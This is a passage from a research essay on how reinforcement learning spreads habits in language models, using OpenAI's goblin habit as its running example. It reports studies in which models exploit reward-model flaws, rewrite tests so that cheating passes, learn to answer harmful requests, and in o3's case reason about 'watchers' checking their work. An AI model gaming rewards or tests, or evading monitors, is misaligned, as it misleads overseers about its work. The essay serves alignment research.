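The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. They left the other five out of this training, including a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

After only reading the documents, the model showed the 52 behaviours about as often as the original Haiku did. But once the researchers had trained it on the 47 flaws, it also exploited the other five much more often. The results were similar when they left out different sets of five. Without the documents, the same training had a much smaller effect on behaviours it did not reward, so the model's knowledge of the flaws mattered.

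The model may have learned to do whatever reward models like, since this concept covered all 47 behaviours. But the documents also presented the 52 flaws as a group, so rewarding most of them might have made the rest more common by association, even if the model used no concept of a reward model. Rewarding goblins might make gremlins more common in the same way.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes another test that helps to separate these explanations. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw in reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary blocks of code. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer exploited the flaw. In other versions, the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.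 Before the reward training, the model was about equally likely to adopt the preference whoever held it. The training increased the difference between its adoption of reward models' preferences and those of other groups by 11 percentage points, in favour of reward models. Association among the original 52 flaws cannot easily explain this, because the new flaws were not among them.

Sheshadri and colleagues got a less clear result when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers instead of reinforcement learning. The model learned to exploit the held-out flaws, but in the test with news articles it favoured reward models only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. Association therefore remains a plausible explanation for this model.

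They also found a feature in the model's internal activity that was active both on the invented documents and at the points where its answers exploited flaws. This suggests that the different behaviours share a mechanism. However, it is unclear whether the feature represents the concept of reward models, because in the original Llama model it responded mainly to scientific and technical text.

The training method affected how far the behaviour spread. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out flaws less often than before fine-tuning. They suggest that their filter may have kept some answers that missed a chance to exploit one of these flaws, and that the model imitated the omission. DPO would be less affected because it learns from the differences between two answers, and both might have missed the same chance.

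Marks and colleagues show that a model can learn the general concept, but they don't show that ordinary training usually leads to it. The invented documents made the concept easy for the model to draw on, and the 47 rewarded behaviours had little else in common. Rewarding one playful personality does much less to make a model associate its habits with a grader.

### Does training favour reward-seeking?

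Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will usually not make reward their main goal. Rewarding an agent for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it, but does not automatically create plans to obtain reward. Turner sees no more reason to expect an agent to start out with plans about reward than with plans about the blue walls of its training room.

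Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting agents that earn reward also selects agents that reach red objects. He compares this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

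Critics can also point to proofs that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that these proofs require the agent to explore far more than real agents do. Even if the proofs applied, they would not show which concept a model learns, because a policy could earn the maximum reward on every training prompt using any concept that fits those prompts.

In November 2022, Turner withdrew the claim that reward in general reinforces the computations that came before it. Policy-gradient training changes whichever weights would make the rewarded answer more likely, so it can strengthen the influence of a feature that was active in the network but had no effect on the answer. Knowing exactly how a model produced a goblin joke therefore isn't enough to predict which concept the update would strengthen.

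Turner also makes two exceptions that matter for language models. First, he acknowledges that training on many different tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, because such reasoning could help with all of them, while each task-specific habit helps with only a few. Second, he has not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Marks and colleagues' model falls under both exceptions, so it is not a direct counterexample to his argument.

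The behavioural selection model, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2025, describes training as a competition between patterns of reasoning. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces tends to earn reward. A language model might make the same joke out of habit or because it predicts a high score, and it would earn the same reward either way. Selection cannot separate these two patterns, so the outcome depends on which was stronger at the start and how each responds to training. Turner similarly argues that selection alone does not favour reward-seeking over other successful patterns.

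*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, likewise finds that what a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first, because early advantages grow.

*Physics of RL* turns the idea of behavioural selection into a simple mathematical model. For one task, the average reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the share of answers in which the model reasons about how to get reward, s is the average reward of those answers, and l is the average reward of the rest. If s is larger than l, reward-seeking becomes more common. But practice raises both s and l, so l may catch up with s as the model gets better at the task itself, before reward-seeking has spread.

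The number of tasks matters because learning on one can carry over to others. Suppose an increase in reward-seeking on one task raises it on every other task by a tenth as much. With 101 tasks trained equally, reward-seeking then grows 11 times as fast on each task as it would with a single task. If ordinary skills hardly carry over, even reward-seeking that starts out rare can overtake them when there are enough tasks. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks it needs, and plotting these two quantities on logarithmic scales gives nearly a straight line.

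The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over to new tasks better than the alternatives do. Arithmetic and clear writing also help with many tasks, and neither involves thinking about reward. Reward-seeking may also depend on the ordinary skills it is supposed to compete with, since a language model that knows a grader likes jokes still has to be able to write funny ones. A defender of the *Physics of RL* model could reply that a language model with this skill would still benefit from working out when a grader wants jokes, instead of learning this separately for every task. No one has established how large these effects are in real training, and the paper presents its model as a source of hypotheses to test on small language models.

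### Predictions for a style reward

These arguments lead to different predictions for a reward like OpenAI's Nerdy one. If Turner is right, the model should learn writing habits, such as making creature jokes in situations that resemble its training. Telling it what reward models score highly should have no more effect than telling it what mathematicians like.

Under Redwood's model, the reward alone doesn't give a firm prediction, because all four concepts in the table fit it. Researchers would also need to know how the starting language model handles playful requests. If it already tends to treat them as requests for jokes, "be playful" has an advantage, but if it tends to reason about what a grader would want, training could strengthen that pattern instead. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest measuring how easily the language model can use each concept as well as how often it does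 so.

If language models resemble Brown and Young's agents, their training history should also matter. A model whose earlier training rewarded playfulness would respond to the Nerdy reward mainly by becoming more playful, and would learn less to mention goblins. But if a model had already learned to mention goblins, the habit could survive later training that did not penalise it.

In *Physics of RL*, which concept a model learns depends partly on the number of different rewards. With a single personality, a habit of being playful works as well as reasoning about the grader. With dozens of personalities, no single style would score well on all of them, but a model could do so either by giving each grader what it scores highly or by following each personality's description, as the developer wants. These two strategies would lead to different behavior where a reward had a flaw. The Nerdy description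 did not mention creatures, so a model that followed it might use them only occasionally, while a model that had learned what the grader scores highly would use them whenever it predicted that they would raise the score.

Marks and colleagues' test with news articles could show whether a model has learned what the grader rewards. Researchers could tell a model with a goblin habit that reward models give higher scores to answers that mention pixies, tell it in other prompts that academic reviewers give those higher scores, and compare how often pixies appear. To distinguish the other concepts, they could ask for playful answers on subjects where goblins would be out of place, then count the goblins, the other creatures and the jokes without any creature. OpenAI's post does not mention any such test.

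## Habits that arise without any reward preference for them

A habit can become more common because the answers that contain it happen to score well, even if the reward favours neither the habit nor anything that comes with it. Drift is a change in a word's prevalence caused only by this kind of luck.

### A random walk between two words

Suppose a model illustrates every explanation with either a goblin or a gnome, and at first chooses each half the time. A grader gives clear explanations a reward of 1 and unclear ones 0, and half of the explanations are clear whichever creature they mention. The model writes four explanations per round. When two of the four are clear, GRPO gives the clear ones an advantage of +1 and the unclear ones −1.

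Let L be the logarithm of the odds of a goblin. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a policy-gradient update changes L by a step size times the sum of the goblin answers' advantages. With a deliberately large step size of 0.2, four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Clear answers | Unclear answers | Sum of goblin advantages | Goblin prevalence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 goblins | 2 gnomes | +2 | 60% |
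| 2 | 1 goblin, 1 gnome | 2 goblins | −1 | 55% |
| 3 | 2 goblins, 2 gnomes | None | 0 | 55% |
| 4 | 2 goblins | 1 goblin, 1 gnome | +1 | 60% |

If the gnome answers had been the clear ones in round 1, goblins would have fallen to 40%. The two outcomes were equally likely, so the expected change in L is zero. But the actual changes accumulate, so L follows a random walk. At this step size, one creature reaches 90% after about 180 rounds on average, and 99% after roughly ten times as many.

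The walk slows down near the extremes because most groups then mention only one kind of creature. If all four answers mention goblins, their advantages cancel out and L doesn't change. If gnomes appear in 0.1% of answers, 99.6% of groups of four don't mention them. Their prevalence never reaches zero in this model, but it can stay too low for anyone to notice for a very long time.

A second run with fresh random samples could just as easily end up with gnomes. Even if the model starts out mentioning goblins twice as often as gnomes, goblins are the first to reach 99% in only about 58% of runs.

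*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses how random rewards affect the variety of a policy with two options. On average, variety falls when the more common option has less than about 82% of the probability and rises when it has more. Individual runs can still go to either extreme.

GRPO's way of calculating advantages removes one source of drift. If every rollout for a prompt gets the same reward, as in round 3, all the advantages are zero, so the model doesn't change. An algorithm that used the raw rewards would reinforce all four answers, so whichever creature happened to come up more often than usual would become more likely.

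But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so a judge whose scores vary slightly at random can cause as much drift as one that responds to real differences in clarity.

Over a long run, a real preference should outweigh chance. Suppose goblin explanations were clear 52.5% of the time and gnome explanations 47.5%. While both creatures remain common, the effect of this uplift matches the typical effect of chance after about 130 rounds. After 13,000 rounds it is ten times the effect of chance, because the effect of uplift grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the effect of chance grows only with the square root. Drift should matter most in short runs and for words with almost no uplift. A KL penalty also limits drift by pulling the two words back towards their starting ratio.

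### Random rewards and a common habit

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with no KL penalty. They gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, so the reward favoured no answer over any other. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

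The model's habit of writing Python code, which it had no means of running, also became more common. The share of answers containing code rose from 65.0% before training to 95.6% under random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, so this shift alone would add about ten points to accuracy, or roughly half the gain. The researchers mention that less repetition could also have helped.

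When they lowered the reward probability to 0.001, accuracy still improved, though at a different speed. Each round had 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so on average only about one prompt per round had a rewarded answer, and the others produced no update. Dividing by the standard deviation gave that answer an advantage of about 3.9. When they set the probability to zero, the model did not change.

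Drift would not make the same habit grow in run after run. Shao and colleagues suggest that the consistent growth came from clipping, a rule that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, here 20%, and stops penalising it after a 20% fall. Clipping takes effect only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts.

For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is unreachable. If its probability falls below its lower limit of 68%, penalties no longer lower it but rewards can still raise it, so clipping can only push it upwards. A token with a probability of 2% has an upper limit of 2.4%, above which rewards no longer raise it but penalties can still lower it. Clipping therefore limits increases in the probability of rare tokens but not common ones. In June 2025 the researchers presented this as a hypothesis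 and left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues presents it as the explanation.

When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably increased the use of code. Results varied widely with the random seed. Some runs reached high accuracy and others got worse, as expected from drift. The researchers also avoided clipping by making only one update per batch. Accuracy then stayed within a stable range, but those runs had an eighth as many updates.

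Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which either wrote no code or wrote it badly. For example, OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98.0% of its answers but was right only 21.0% of the time when it did, compared with 40.0% when it didn't. Strengthening a common habit improves accuracy only if the habit is useful, but a verbal tic does not have to be useful to become more common under random rewards.

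### The dispute over clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. By their calculation, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, so they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

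The improvement without clipping suggests much more strongly than the calculation does that clipping doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time, so its effects partly cancel. A push one seventeenth as large would catch up with it after about 300 updates if it always pointed the same way.

The two groups agree that clipping concentrates the model's output. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. In Chen and colleagues' runs, variety fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping could therefore make a common verbal habit more common, whatever its effect on accuracy.

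Chen and colleagues think the gains depend on how strong the model is relative to the problems it trains on. A version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before the training became unstable. On harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed something like a random walk. The researchers argue that random rewards do less damage when most answers are already right. This would explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve, because under random rewards the average advantage of a correct answer is zero however many answers are correct.

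Memorisation may explain part of the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation shortcuts.

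Accuracy can also change a lot without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiment, a prompt unrelated to the task improved the same model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4%. The rise in code is easier to interpret because the researchers counted answers containing the string "python". Memorisation could still have contributed if the memorised solutions contained code.

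### The vocabulary of o3's reasoning

Clipping favours habits that are already common, so it can't easily explain why a model would start using previously rare words. The best-known example of a model doing this is o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. It writes out its reasoning before answering, and published excerpts of that reasoning contain long strings of "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" with no apparent meaning.

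The vocabulary also appears outside these unusual excerpts. Researchers found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The strange words were also more common when o3 answered science questions than in tests for deceptive behaviour, so the tests did not provoke them.

OpenAI has said that it does not train against its models' reasoning text. If so, no grader could have rewarded the word "disclaim" directly, as one might reward "goblin". Training could still have reinforced the word indirectly, either because it helped the model reach correct answers or because it happened to appear in reasoning that did.

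In March 2026, OpenAI described how some of o3's other terms changed during the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities, before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more frequent and increasingly referred to whatever might be checking or scoring the model's work. The model also used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in five tests. The name seems to come from Redwood Research, but the model used it loosely in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

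"Watchers" still makes sense as a word for people who are watching, but OpenAI associates "disclaim" and "illusions" with passages where the reasoning has broken down. The two groups of words may well have different causes.

### Accidents, private language and later training

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, October 2025), published before this OpenAI analysis, lists six possible causes of such text. One is that the words are accidental by-products of successful reasoning. If a model reasons well, gets stuck repeating "disclaim", and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning.

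A few such accidents are not enough to create a lasting habit, because training also penalises the repetition when the answer is wrong. The repetition has to follow good reasoning more often than bad (hitchhiking) or gain from a run of luck (drift). A commenter on 1a3orn's post quoted a Meta report on its coding model CWM. During that model's training, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later when some successful rollouts contained it. This confirms that training can reinforce gibberish, but it doesn't show whether the later increase came from chance or from a new association with success.

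Alternatively, the words may form a more efficient private language. 1a3orn points out that removing them should greatly harm the model's performance if the model uses them to reason, but make little difference if they are accidents.

A researcher ran a version of this test on QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, using difficult science questions. When the reasoning became illegible, the researcher cut it off and made the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. The illegible text may have been useful, but the cut also gave the model less time to reason. Cutting off legible reasoning at similar points would show how much of the loss came from stopping early.

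The same researcher took 100 samples per question and found an average correlation of only 0.061 between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. If illegible reasoning were more powerful, it should have produced more correct answers than legible reasoning did. The near-zero correlation fits drift, but it was measured on a finished model, and the strange words might have helped earlier in training.

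An explanation called vestigial reasoning fits both results. In this account, the words carry no reasoning themselves, but the model has come to rely on them to continue because training accidentally reinforced them. They might, for example, prompt the next step or give the network extra rounds of computation. Deleting them would then hurt performance, even though training could have settled on other words. Replacing "disclaim" throughout with another word would help show whether the model needs that particular word.

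1a3orn also suggests that meaningless text could help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought. In one excerpt, o3 repeats several words at length, writes that it is going insane and should step back, and then returns to the question. The repetition may have helped, but o3 might equally have recovered in spite of it.

Saving tokens is a less likely benefit, since repeating "disclaim" ten times takes more tokens than leaving it out. Even shorthand may not save tokens. DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with a penalty for long reasoning, often drops words and abbreviates names. In one passage, its shorthand took 92 tokens, while the same passage with the words written out took 89. The model may have been imitating people's hurried notes.

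Some researchers think that reasoning text becomes strange because nothing in the reward requires it to stay readable. DeepSeek's R1 provides some support for this, since its reasoning mixed languages until the company added a reward for keeping to one. That reward slightly reduced performance, perhaps because mixing languages was useful or because the new reward competed with the one for correct answers. In either case, some of the change in the text could have improved performance, so the lack of a reward for readability does not by itself show that the text changed without any reward preference.

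If o3's words had stable meanings, we might expect the model to understand them in a user's message. One user reported that OpenAI's models seemed confused by the words in messages. This is slight evidence against a private language, though the user was not fully convinced by it. A critic objected that a model may treat its own reasoning and a user's message as separate channels, so the same word can have different effects in each.

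A later training stage seems to have caused most of o3's repetition. According to a researcher who studied its transcripts, the extreme loops appeared almost entirely after safety training, which followed capabilities training and included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. Before safety training, o3 already used words in shifted senses but did not repeat them at such length. The most widely quoted passages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of reward training alone. Safety training might explain how much o3 repeated itself, but not which words it repeated.

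Some of o3's odd words reappeared in GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Excerpts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, include "illusions" and "marinade". The later models may have inherited these words by sharing o3's base model or learning from its reasoning. If the three models instead developed them separately, the recurrence would be strong evidence against drift, because random drift is unlikely to produce the same strange words three times.

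### Repeating the run

To test whether a word spread through drift or a hidden uplift, a developer can repeat the training from the same starting model, with the same prompts, reward and settings but a different random seed. If "disclaim" spread only by chance in the first run, its use should be about as likely to fall as to rise in each new run, so the chance of a rise in all of five new runs is about 3%. If it had an uplift, its use should rise in most of them.

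The developer has to choose the word before starting the new runs, because among 10,000 words with no uplift, about 300 would rise in all five runs by luck. The word also has to appear in enough rollouts for training to affect it. A run in which the model never writes "disclaim" gives little information about that word's uplift.

If a word became more common in every training run, that would rule out drift, but it wouldn't show that the reward favoured the word itself. A hitchhiking word would also rise every time, and clipping could strengthen the same common habit in each run. Repeating the training with random rewards would help to identify the effect of clipping, because a habit that grows just as much with random rewards doesn't depend on what the reward favours. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as controls for claims about accuracy, and they would work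 equally well for claims about words.

The computation required is manageable for small models. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight processors, so ten would take about 1,900 processor-hours. That is less than a fifth of the lowest figure Lambert gives for a single run in research on scaling reinforcement learning. But a small model may never develop a vocabulary like o3's.

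For a large model, a developer could save money by starting several short runs from a checkpoint saved just before the word began to spread. OpenAI compared checkpoints when it tracked "watchers", so it may already have a suitable one. Later reinforcement learning runs at OpenAI also increased the models' reasoning about how they were being graded or monitored, so that subject probably didn't arise by chance. The name a model gives the grader could still differ between runs, so OpenAI would need to count other names as well.

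## How a rewarded habit spreads to other settings and later models

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also became more common in answers written without that prompt. A prompt changes what a language model computes but not its weights, so training under one prompt can also change the model's answers under others.

### From one prompt to all prompts

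Suppose the model compares a memory leak to a goblin under the Nerdy prompt, and its answer scores above average. The update makes "goblin" more likely at that point in the answer by slightly changing many weights. Some of those weights affect the output only when the Nerdy prompt is present, but others also affect it in ordinary conversations, for instance when the subject is a software bug or the sentence is a comparison. The model therefore becomes slightly more likely to mention a goblin when a user with no personality selected asks about a memory leak.

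Ordinary prompts in the same training run won't necessarily undo this. If answers that mention goblins score no better or worse on those prompts than other answers, the updates leave the habit unchanged on average. A KL penalty on those prompts or fine-tuning on ordinary answers without goblins would counteract the change.

A very simple model gives a rough estimate of how far the habit should spread. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin appearing are a without the Nerdy prompt and a + n with it. The reward acts on the sum a + n, so gradient training raises both numbers equally. If the odds under the prompt rise tenfold, half of the rise in log-odds comes from a, so the odds without the prompt rise by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

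OpenAI instead saw nearly the same relative rise in both conditions. This suggests that almost all of the change was in something the two conditions share, such as what the model puts in a playful comparison. Suppose half of Nerdy responses contain a playful comparison but only 0.5% of other responses do, and training raises the share of these comparisons that feature a goblin from 2% to 20%. Goblins then go from 1% to 10% of Nerdy responses and from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others. Both rates rise tenfold, even though the model makes playful comparisons no more often than before.

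Counting the playful comparisons in each condition would test this explanation, but OpenAI has not published such a count. It is still possible that a second reward slightly favoured creatures everywhere.

Training can mostly confine a behaviour to one setting by penalising it elsewhere. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in their original form. After 60 steps, the share of seriously harmful answers to new maths versions had risen from 8% to 82%. The share rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for plain requests.

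The penalty may not fully explain the result, because gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the plain test requests even before this training. Still, the design penalised the rewarded behaviour outside its intended setting, and OpenAI's account of the Nerdy training doesn't mention a penalty of this kind.

### Asking for the habit during training

Developers can also limit how far an unwanted habit spreads by using inoculation prompting. In the training examples, they instruct the model to show the habit, then they leave that instruction out when people use the model.

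Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to short maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then showed both traits on unrelated requests. The researchers repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" as the system prompt for every example. Tested without that prompt, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model didn't use capitals in the test but still often answered in Spanish.

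Their explanation is that the prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, so training does little to make Spanish more likely in general but still has to teach the capitals. As this explanation predicts, the meaning of the prompt matters. In an experiment with insecure code, a prompt that described the flaws in the code reduced the unwanted side effects, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws did not.

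Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out a behaviour before training and how well it protected against that behaviour afterwards. The two measures had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out the behaviour, probably because the model had not learned to follow instructions.

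The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but not for creatures. Playfulness is like the Spanish in the Spanish experiment, and the goblins are like the capital letters. The prompt already made playful answers likely, so the model had less to learn about playfulness from the reward, but it could still learn to mention goblins. On this reading, inoculation research doesn't conflict with OpenAI's account, and even suggests that the goblins should have spread more readily than the playfulness.

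Wichers and colleagues report a similar split in a small model they fine-tuned on answers that praised the user and agreed with the user's solution to a maths problem. Asking the model for praise during training made it praise users less afterwards, but mostly didn't reduce its tendency to agree with wrong solutions.

The comparison is imperfect because a request for playful language probably makes goblins somewhat more likely, even if it doesn't mention them. The Nerdy prompt should therefore have limited the habit's spread to some extent, but the nearly equal rise with and without the prompt suggests that it had very little effect.

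A result from Zhao and colleagues is harder to reconcile. Their models learned to mention goblins under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, which doesn't ask for goblins either, and then seldom mentioned them under other prompts. The way the researchers made the training answers may explain this. Qwen3-4B wrote them under the same sentence plus an instruction to always include a goblin, so their nerdy style matched the prompt even though the goblins did not. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the inoculation effect to training under any fixed prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the habit spread widely from "You are a helpful assistant", which was also a fixed prompt.

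Both original papers on inoculation studied only supervised fine-tuning. Developers have since tried it in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude models, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* says that it only partly protects against reward hacking there, meaning the exploitation of flaws in a reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem when the training prompt pointed to a loophole, but almost never after the researchers removed that hint. The technique can be very sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction beginning "Behave as if" worked much better than an otherwise identical one beginning "Respond as if".

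Inoculation also does not fully remove the behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), other prompts can bring it back, especially prompts that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that even some harmless system prompts can do this. A model inoculated against mentioning goblins might still mention them when a user asks for a whimsical explanation.

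A developer could test inoculation on the goblin habit by adding "You like to compare things to goblins" to the Nerdy prompt during training only. But the developer has to know about a habit to write such a prompt, so inoculation can't prevent habits that nobody has noticed.

### Models trained to have a character

Developers also try to give a model a stable character before further reinforcement learning, often by training it on a constitution, which is a document describing how the model should behave. In principle, a reward that conflicts with that character might then change the model's behavior less.

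Khursheed and colleagues tested this by teaching gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. They fine-tuned the model on invented documents about the rules and on answers that followed them. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another language model judged whether answers obeyed the constitution. The resulting models almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model rarely did.

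Training on the constitution delayed the effect of the later training on harmful maths problems but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps the two rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65% at 120 steps. The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because models trained on a constitution without that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly.

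The character-trained models did reason differently. Of their harmful answers, 92% included reasoning that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% of the original model's after the same training.

In a second experiment, the reward came from coding tasks that allowed cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. They still cheated less than the original model on short text tasks unlike the coding environments, so some of the character persisted outside the rewarded tasks. However, the preference for America often weakened, even though neither reward was related to it.

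A line in a constitution about using metaphors sparingly probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to mention goblins if the reward favours them. The conflict between the constitution and the reward would be much milder than in these experiments, since a goblin joke breaks no serious rule and a model could easily treat one as the playful language its prompt asked for. This prediction extrapolates from a single fairly small model.

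### Penalties and gradient routing

Developers can penalise a known habit during training, but the model can then switch to a different word. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model that they trained to answer simple questions. A correct answer earned 1 point. On questions about colour, the model also earned 0.1 points for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite".

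With no intervention, the model came to use "indeed" and "actually" often. The researchers then penalised answers flagged by a detector they had built to miss "indeed", and the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Bogdanovici predicted this kind of substitution for the goblins, though here the substitute continued to earn reward.

Gradient routing uses the detector to choose which weights to update, and leaves the reward unchanged. Ward and colleagues add two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. Flagged answers update only the second set, while all other answers update both. After training, the researchers delete the second set, which ideally removes the habit. Avoiding the detector doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't favour words that the detector misses.

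The model also has to work well after the deletion, so the researchers run some of the training with the discard set switched off, on tasks where the unwanted behaviour earns no extra reward.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The detector caught only one way of cheating, which was to replace the test with one that always passed. The results were:

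| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | Flagged cheating stopped, but the model removed a constraint from the test in about 26% of attempts |
| Both sets updated on every answer, then one deleted | Cheating in about 22% of attempts |
| Gradient routing, before deletion | Flagged cheating in up to 38% of attempts |
| Gradient routing, after deletion | Almost no cheating of any kind |

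On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Inoculation prompting reduced but did not eliminate cheating in the main experiment, and did as well as routing when only half the prompts allowed cheating.

The most useful result for the goblin problem is that routing also prevented forms of cheating that the detector missed. Routing with a detector for "goblin" and "gremlin" might similarly prevent a wider habit of mentioning scruffy creatures, including the unlisted raccoons and pigeons, but only if the model uses much the same weights for all of them. The developer would still have to know at least one of the words. Nobody has reported testing routing on a stylistic habit in a model close to the size of GPT-5.4.

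### From one model to the next

A habit can also pass to a later model when rollouts from an earlier one become fine-tuning examples, a feedback loop that OpenAI describes.

As an illustration, suppose that each generation makes "goblin" 2.75 times as common, which is the increase OpenAI measured after the launch of GPT-5.1:

| Model | Responses that mention a goblin |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 in 10,000 |
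| First generation | 1 in 3,636 |
| Second generation | 1 in 1,322 |
| Third generation | 1 in 481 |

Almost no one would notice the word at first, but a regular user could eventually see it every few weeks. The starting rate and the constant factor are invented.

Imitation alone does not produce a factor above one, because a perfect copy mentions goblins as often as the model it copies. If only a tenth of the examples come from the earlier model and the rest never mention goblins, imitation should cut the rate to roughly a tenth of the earlier model's. For the overall factor to reach 2.75, the selection of examples and the later rewards would then have to make goblin mentions about 27.5 times as common.

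In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow over repeated rounds of this kind. They gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone, and trained each new model on the previous one's output. When every round began with a fresh copy of the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. Growth was rare, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it, but almost disappeared within six rounds when they started with 26. When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse, in one case turning into strings of lucky emoji.

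The traits grew much more reliably when the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) and kept training the same weights. Each round trained the model to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this growth, even with the same kind of preference data.

These results make OpenAI's feedback loop more plausible if a reward or preference favoured creatures in each generation, or if each model continued from the last one's weights. They make it less plausible that copying answers into fine-tuning data was enough alone. OpenAI didn't say in its post whether GPT-5.5 continued from GPT-5.4's weights. Roe and colleagues used a language model to score broad changes of tone, so a single word might spread differently.

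*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that train repeatedly on outputs chosen by both their owner and the public, using the Bradley–Terry formula to model the choices. It proves that no such process can preserve variety, give both parties equal influence and remove all dependence on the starting point, all three at once. A word that happened to be common early on could therefore still affect the outcome after many rounds of training.

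### Preferences in data that never mention them

Removing every example that contains the word may not break the loop, because a preference can sometimes pass between models through data that never mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

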